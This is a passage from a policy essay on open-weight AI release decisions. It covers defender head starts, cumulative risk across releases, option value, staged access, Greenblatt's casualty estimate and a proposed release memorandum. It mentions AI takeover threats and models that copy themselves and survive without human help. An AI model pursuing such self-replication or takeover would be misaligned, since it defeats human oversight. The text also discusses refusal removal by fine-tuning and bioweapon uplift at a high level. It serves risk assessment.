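| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Allowing more extreme inputs was enough to bring hosted access almost level with safeguarded open weights. Opportunistic misuse mattered a great deal. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of reference cases when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed at which adversaries found substitutes mattered less. Hosted access was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest.

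Commey's model is also useful for judging the value of giving defenders a head start. A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. With the illustrative rates, and defenders who take about five months on average, the chance of this is about 50% with a four-month head start and 70% with a one-year head start. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries found a substitute in three months on average, a one-year head start would give an 11% chance, and no head start, however long, could raise it above 11.1%.

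Commey assumes that the two groups' waits for a substitute are independent, which limits how far these results apply to competition between open models. The assumption excludes any event that gives both groups a substitute at once, such as the publication of another open model. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. If most substitutes arrive that way, withholding a model delays both groups about equally. The claim that withholding hurts defenders more then depends on theft and other routes that only the adversaries can use.

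Those routes may matter most for states. If a state already has an equivalent model, withholding another does not change what the state can do and may deprive defenders of a tool. But the developer may still have good reason to keep the weights from less capable attackers. Commey's model takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input rather than estimating it, and nobody has yet measured how long each group takes to find a substitute. A developer can therefore use the calculation to identify the facts it needs, but not to determine whether a particular release is safe enough.

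### The case against holding open models back

The guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that measures with fewer drawbacks could not reduce. It objects to keeping open models permanently behind the frontier mainly because everyone who needs the best models would then depend on a few large companies. Those users could not inspect the models properly, adapt them freely or guarantee that their data stayed private.

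The number of adapted models is some evidence of what people gain from open weights. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. Even a three-month delay, if applied to every open release, would keep users of open models permanently behind. The loss would be greatest for people who need both the newest abilities and control over their own copy.

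AI Frontiers also relies on barriers outside the model, and accepts that governments might require external evaluations before a release and a documented decision that covers foreseeable risks. Someone who holds this view could therefore still want fine-tuning tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

The essay's August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is no longer true of hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases. An attacker could then steal a user's files if the user merely visited a malicious website.

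In early October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. He based this on GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. More than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public evidence of much change. On this view, an open Mythos would have accelerated an existing problem without creating a new kind of disaster.

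A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and emergency teams were working hard to fix the flaws people found. Lambert expected an expensive change in how companies work with software, but admitted being nervous about this prediction.

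The calm in September is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. Defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3. An April release would have given attackers the same abilities before defenders had done any of that work.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders benefit from publication too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure and national incident responders could keep a model vetted in advance on their own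 machines, even if its weights are not published. That might have suited Hugging Face during its breach, but it would do little for volunteer maintainers.

### When small steps add up

Suppose developers agree to publish any model that adds no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of the catastrophic attack in the earlier example. With existing open models, that chance is 3 in 1,000. If developers publish two models a year for five years, and each adds the full 1 in 1,000, the chance rises to 13 in 1,000 without anyone breaking the rule. Over the next ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 12%, compared with 3% if they had published none of the ten.

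Bengio and colleagues object in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one adds little. A developer that always compares its model with the latest ones will not notice this increase, because each release becomes part of the next developer's baseline.

Counting future substitutes makes the problem worse. Each of the ten developers could correctly say that if it alone had held back, the next release would have brought the same danger six months later. By that reasoning, each release adds a total risk of only 1 in 2,000, and the ten assessments sum to 5 in 1,000. But compared with a world in which all ten developers held back, the releases together would add about 27 in 1,000 over the five years, so the assessments would leave out more than four-fifths of the added risk.

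AISI's results on hacking fit this pattern. The gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same since July, while the open models have become more capable. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could match a closed model from June on networks with stronger defences. A developer that looked only at its distance from the frontier would see little change, even though anyone with the hardware could now attempt harder attacks.

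One reply is to limit the total risk. If developers agreed that open models must not raise the yearly chance above 8 in 1,000, five of the ten releases would fit within the limit. The sixth would have to wait, even though it would add no more risk than the first. If better patching and DNA screening then lowered the chance by 2 in 1,000, developers could publish two more models. Developers who wanted to publish would therefore have a reason to help pay for these defences.

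A company that only matched existing open models would add almost nothing to the total, because an attacker gains little from a tenth model that gives the same help as nine others. This weakens a complaint newer companies could make, that earlier ones had used up the limit. The limit would mainly constrain anyone who wanted to publish something more dangerous than people could already download. That could still slow useful progress, especially if the same abilities help defenders.

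The total would also be hard to measure. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe to the nearest 1 in 1,000, so developers would need a substitute measure with a fixed baseline. They could repeat Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial every year, with a comparison group that used only the internet. If that group also received last year's models, the trial would measure each year's increase but not the accumulated one. Even with an internet-only group, researchers would need to account for the AI-written answers that ordinary search now includes.

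A developer cannot enforce such a limit on its rivals. If they exceed it, the developer may reasonably ask how much its own restraint still achieves, and the third baseline is the right one for that question. It should then judge the answer by the size of the possible harm. In the example, withholding a model for six months lowers the chance of an attack by 1 in 2,000. If the attack would kill a million people, withholding the model prevents 500 deaths on average. The developer would have to weigh those deaths against the benefits of publishing six months earlier.

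## Deciding on a step that cannot be undone

A developer that holds back its weights for six months may learn in that time whether DNA suppliers passed their tests, or whether somebody restored the knowledge that a rival had filtered out of a similar model. It can act on that news because it can still choose whether to publish. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. A simple sum of expected benefits and harms omits this value.

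### Where option value comes from

The idea dates from the 1970s, when economists were studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined activities whose environmental costs are uncertain in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their main example, a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but they cannot undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

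Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the mathematics. Someone chooses now, then learns the facts, and can choose again if they have not yet taken the irreversible step. Let G be what they would gain by taking the step later instead of never. In slightly simplified notation:

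option value = E[max(G, 0)] − max(E[G], 0)

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. In the first term, the person learns G before choosing, so they take the step when G is positive and decline when it is negative. In the second, they must make the later choice today, knowing only the average of G. The first term can never be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their decision.

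Sunstein quotes three conditions that Fisher set out for option value: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing it with time, and at least one irreversible choice. Publishing weights involves both uncertainty and irreversibility. Whether time will reduce the uncertainty depends on the barrier. After a year, we may well know how far fine-tuning costs have fallen, but still know little about whether any terrorist group wants to make a biological weapon. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the ignorance.

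### A worked case over three years

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model brings society 10 units of benefit a year for three years. It causes 2 units of harm a year while the barriers to misuse hold, and 40 a year once they fall. The barriers have a 30% chance of falling at the start of year two, and everyone then knows whether they have.

| Choice | Total if the barriers hold (70%) | Total if they fall (30%) | Average |
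|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +24 | −52 | +1.2 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if they hold | +16 | 0 | +11.2 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that counts present barriers subtracts a yearly harm of 2 from a yearly benefit of 10 and multiplies by three years, which gives +24. This assumes that harm stays at its release-day level for all three years.

If the barriers fall, publishing brings 8 units in year one and loses 30 in each of the next two, for a total of −52. Weighting the two totals by their chances gives 16.8 − 15.6, or +1.2. This is still positive, so a developer that allowed for the possible fall, but considered only whether to publish now or never, would publish.

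Waiting gives up the 8 units from year one. If the barriers hold, the developer then publishes and society gains 8 units in each of the two remaining years. If they fall, the developer keeps the weights private and the total is zero. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 70% of 16, or 11.2 units. This is 10 units more than publishing now, because waiting gives up 8 units but avoids a 30% chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 18.

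In Fisher's formula, G is 16 if the barriers hold and −60 if they fall, with an average of −6.8. Someone who had to settle the later choice today would therefore choose never to publish and get zero, so the option value is 11.2. The OECD's measure compares waiting with the best commitment available today, publishing now for +1.2, so it gives 10.

If p is the chance that the barriers fall, waiting avoids an average loss of 60p but gives up 8, so publishing now is better only if p is below about 13%. The average value of publishing now stays positive until p reaches about 32%. Between those two figures, a developer that forecasts the risk correctly but ignores the option to wait will publish too early, which is the mistake Henry described.

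A rival can make publishing now the better choice. If another developer will publish an equivalent model in year two, whatever the first developer does and whether or not the barriers fall, the first developer's choice affects only year one. Publishing now then gains that year's 8 units. With a 30% chance that the barriers fall, publishing now is better only if the rival is more than about 56% likely to go ahead. If the rival would publish only if the barriers held, it would do no harm if they fell, so waiting would keep its full 10-unit advantage.

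### What the case leaves out

In this case, the developer learns for certain whether the barriers have fallen. A real review could miss the change, and the developer would then publish after the barriers had fallen. With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing now only if the review would have at least a 45% chance of detecting that the barriers had fallen when they had.

In this example, we also find out early whether the barriers fall. If they could fall only at the start of year three, publishing now would bring 12.6 units on average, while waiting two years to find out would bring 5.6. Waiting is most valuable when specific evidence is due soon.

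Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not development went ahead. Some information about AI may come only from use. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that slowing AI does not make sense when people can assess a possible harm, such as job losses, only through real deployment. His argument is weaker if they cannot reverse the deployment, because they will have trouble acting on what they learn. A developer can avoid part of this problem by hosting the model before releasing its weights.

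Waiting can cause permanent losses too. Sunstein gives the example of climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which also has lasting risks. Sunstein concludes that "wait and learn" makes sense only if people lose very little by waiting. Hospitals and governments that cannot get open weights this year may build their systems around one company's hosted model and find it hard to leave. Commey's model of who has to wait when a developer withholds its weights allows for one-time losses from controlled access, such as a security breach at the provider or political capture of the provider.

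The case also includes only barriers that hold or fall, but suppliers and software maintainers could use the year to strengthen them, which would make waiting worth more than 11.2.

Option value may matter less in practice than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica that found option value was a reason to conserve more forest, but that ordinary questions about the forest's worth mattered much more. A developer that has only guessed at the benefits and harms of publishing a model's weights will learn more by measuring them than by refining its estimate of option value.

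### Four decision rules

An expected-value rule picks the choice with the best average outcome, so it favours waiting in this case. The rule uses all the available information, but its result depends heavily on the size of the worst outcome. If the harm after a fall were 400 a year instead of 40, publishing now would be better only when the chance of a fall was below about 1%, and few assessors could tell a 1% chance from a 3% one.

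A worst-case rule compares only the worst result of each option, however unlikely. Publishing now could end at −52, so the rule excludes it even if the chance of a fall is one in a million. The rule doesn't favor either waiting or never publishing, since the worst result of each is zero. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for cost-benefit analysis of open releases in general, but argues that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. A fixed limit of this kind is easier to defend than a general worst-case rule, because evaluators can test for a named capability.

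A developer using a safety margin publishes only if publishing would still be right even if its estimates were wrong by a set amount. For example, it might require that publishing remain the better choice even if the true chance of a fall were twice its estimate. In the case, it could then publish only if its estimate were below about 7%. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

Staged access gives the developer more choices. Suppose a hosted service would bring a net benefit of 4 units a year whether or not the outside barriers held, because the host could monitor and ban users. The developer could host the model for a year and publish the weights only if the barriers held. The total would be +20 if they held and +12 if they fell, with an average of +17.6. This option has a better average and a better worst result than the others, but only because the example assumes that hosting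 is fairly safe and still useful.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a more general argument for moving in stages. In its model, a firm can expand a technology but never scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from the technology than society does or bear less of the harm. People learn about the technology both by using it more widely and as time passes.

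Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and whichever of these preferences it has. The regulator caps how far the firm may expand at each date and moves the cap as evidence arrives, and the firm can go slower if its private information is worrying. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. The guarantee holds even for the least favourable kind of firm, but the regulator averages over whether the technology is dangerous, so this differs from a worst-case rule.

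*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) likewise finds that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it is best to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

A speed limit is hard to apply to the last step of an open-weight release, because publication gives the model to everyone at once, whereas a developer can add hosted customers a few at a time. Özcan and colleagues suggest intermediate steps modelled on biomedical collections such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to vetted researchers. Some researchers could download the weights, while others could use the model in a sandbox without obtaining them. The sandbox is safer, because a single leak from a researcher who had downloaded the weights could make the release permanent.

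Thinking Machines Lab's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, but it acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should pause progress. Without those conditions, a model could advance because of commercial pressure.

### Objections to a test of the future

Copies of a model can last indefinitely, so a test that counts only lasting barriers has no natural end date, and the assessor has to choose one. A critic could fairly object that this choice can decide the result. In the worked case, extending the horizon from three years to five would lower the average for publishing now from +1.2 to −5.6.

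The developer can limit this problem by choosing a time period before it adds up benefits and harms, and by using the same period for both. For many models that period will be about two years, after which attackers can probably download a better model.

Another objection is that looking ahead invites speculation, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. But a developer that arrives at +24 has also made a forecast, that the barriers have no chance of falling. In the worked case, it only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 13%. The objection is stronger for the size of the harm, since an assessor who may imagine any disaster can block any release. A developer should therefore count a future fall in the barriers only if it can name the cause and give evidence for it, such as a price trend or a successful attack on a similar model. It should apply the same standard to a rival's expected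 release.

The most serious objection is that the test would block nearly every release, and the worked case partly supports it. Suppose the barriers survive the start of year two but have another 30% chance of falling a year later. Publishing in year two would then bring 4.6 units on average, and waiting again would bring 5.6. The developer would wait until the final year, and if there were no final year, it might never publish.

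Waiting does not resolve a danger that returns every year. A developer that delays release because of such a danger has in effect decided not to publish, and calling the decision a delay would mislead people who are planning to use the model. If the developer does expect to learn something by waiting, it can say what evidence it is waiting for and set a date for deciding.

Developers have still released some open-weight models after tests that don't count removable safeguards. OpenAI released gpt-oss after training it as an attacker might, and Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling after testing versions without refusals. Tse and colleagues would ask only for a simplified evaluation of models much less capable than the best closed ones.

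The burden would fall mostly on people who want the most capable open models. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable to open safely in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that even a release that kills many people could be worthwhile if it prevented something worse. He wrote it after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt asks what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

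Greenblatt estimates that publishing such a model would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes one and closed models have good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

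An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3 points, or for some of the pandemics to be much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that the figure is very uncertain and depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. Early attacks might also inspire others, as mass shootings have.

One reader compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 with deaths from past epidemics and pandemics. From 1900 to 2023, these killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year, equivalent to 2.36 million people in 2025. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that. The comparison makes his figure look less extreme, but it doesn't help much in judging how many people would use a model to attack.

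At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise the world's output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with a closed release of the same model. Greenblatt doubts they would, and concludes that the release would do more harm than good if it had no effect on larger risks.

Greenblatt worries most about a larger risk, that future AI systems will take control from people, and puts its likelihood at about 30%. Open weights could reduce this risk by letting safety researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their internal workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths.

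Greenblatt expects AI takeover and related causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion at today's population. A release would need to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of the estimated pandemic deaths, but increasing it by the same fraction would add as many deaths again. Greenblatt accepts that open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which is probably harmful. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the release would slightly reduce or slightly increase deaths from AI takeover and related causes, which nobody has measured.

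Greenblatt thinks people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against such releases. Greenblatt would not campaign for them either, and describes the release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. In Greenblatt's view, a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

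Greenblatt thinks better DNA screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, and that filtering virology data might cut it by a factor of two or three. The risk would grow over time as scientists designed and described more dangerous viruses, so even someone who accepts the argument has reason to consider the risk after release day.

The argument also holds only for models below a certain level of capability. Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. A developer relying on the argument in December 2026 would have to show that its model could do neither. It would also have to explain why hosted access for safety researchers could not provide most of the same benefit, since Greenblatt says better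 access would make open weights much less valuable.

### What a release memorandum should state

A developer could record its decision in a short memo before publishing the weights. The example entries below are for an imaginary model that is good at finding software flaws.

| Item | What the developer should state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | How long it counts benefits and harms, and why | Two years, when better models will probably be available to download |
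| Barriers credited | Each barrier it relies on, the evidence for it, and when it will stop counting | Refusals: no credit. Patches: credit only on systems whose owners have installed them |
| Attacker | Who might modify the model, who might use the result, and what resources they have | A skilled team with $1 million shares an altered copy, and a criminal gang downloads it |
| Substitutes | What attackers can already use for the same task, and what others are likely to publish | One open model finds similar flaws but cannot exploit them, and a rival has set a release date in March |
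| Margin | How far wrong the assessment could be before the decision changed | The model stays below the threshold even if fine-tuning becomes 36 times cheaper |
| Evidence that would change the decision | Results that would stop or delay publication, and results that would require a response afterwards | Stop if outside testers complete a full network attack. Afterwards, warn software maintainers if an altered copy can do so |

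The substitute has to match the task, because Commey notes that a model may replace another for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Commey would also have the developer estimate separately how long attackers and defenders would wait for a substitute, and how many more people the release would enable to act.

Thinking Machines Lab's account of its decision to release Inkling would fill in part of this memorandum. It names existing open models as the substitutes and does not count refusals as a barrier, but it omits the time horizon, the attacker's budget and the margin. The lab says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier, but not what result would have stopped this release. These gaps matter less for Inkling, which others had already matched, than they would for a model at the frontier.

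The developer will find it harder to explain away a bad result if it writes the entry on evidence before the final tests. Greenblatt wants experts with no stake in the release to examine developers' evaluations and safeguards, and to be free to comment publicly. The developer could give these experts the full memorandum and publish a version without the details that would help an attacker.
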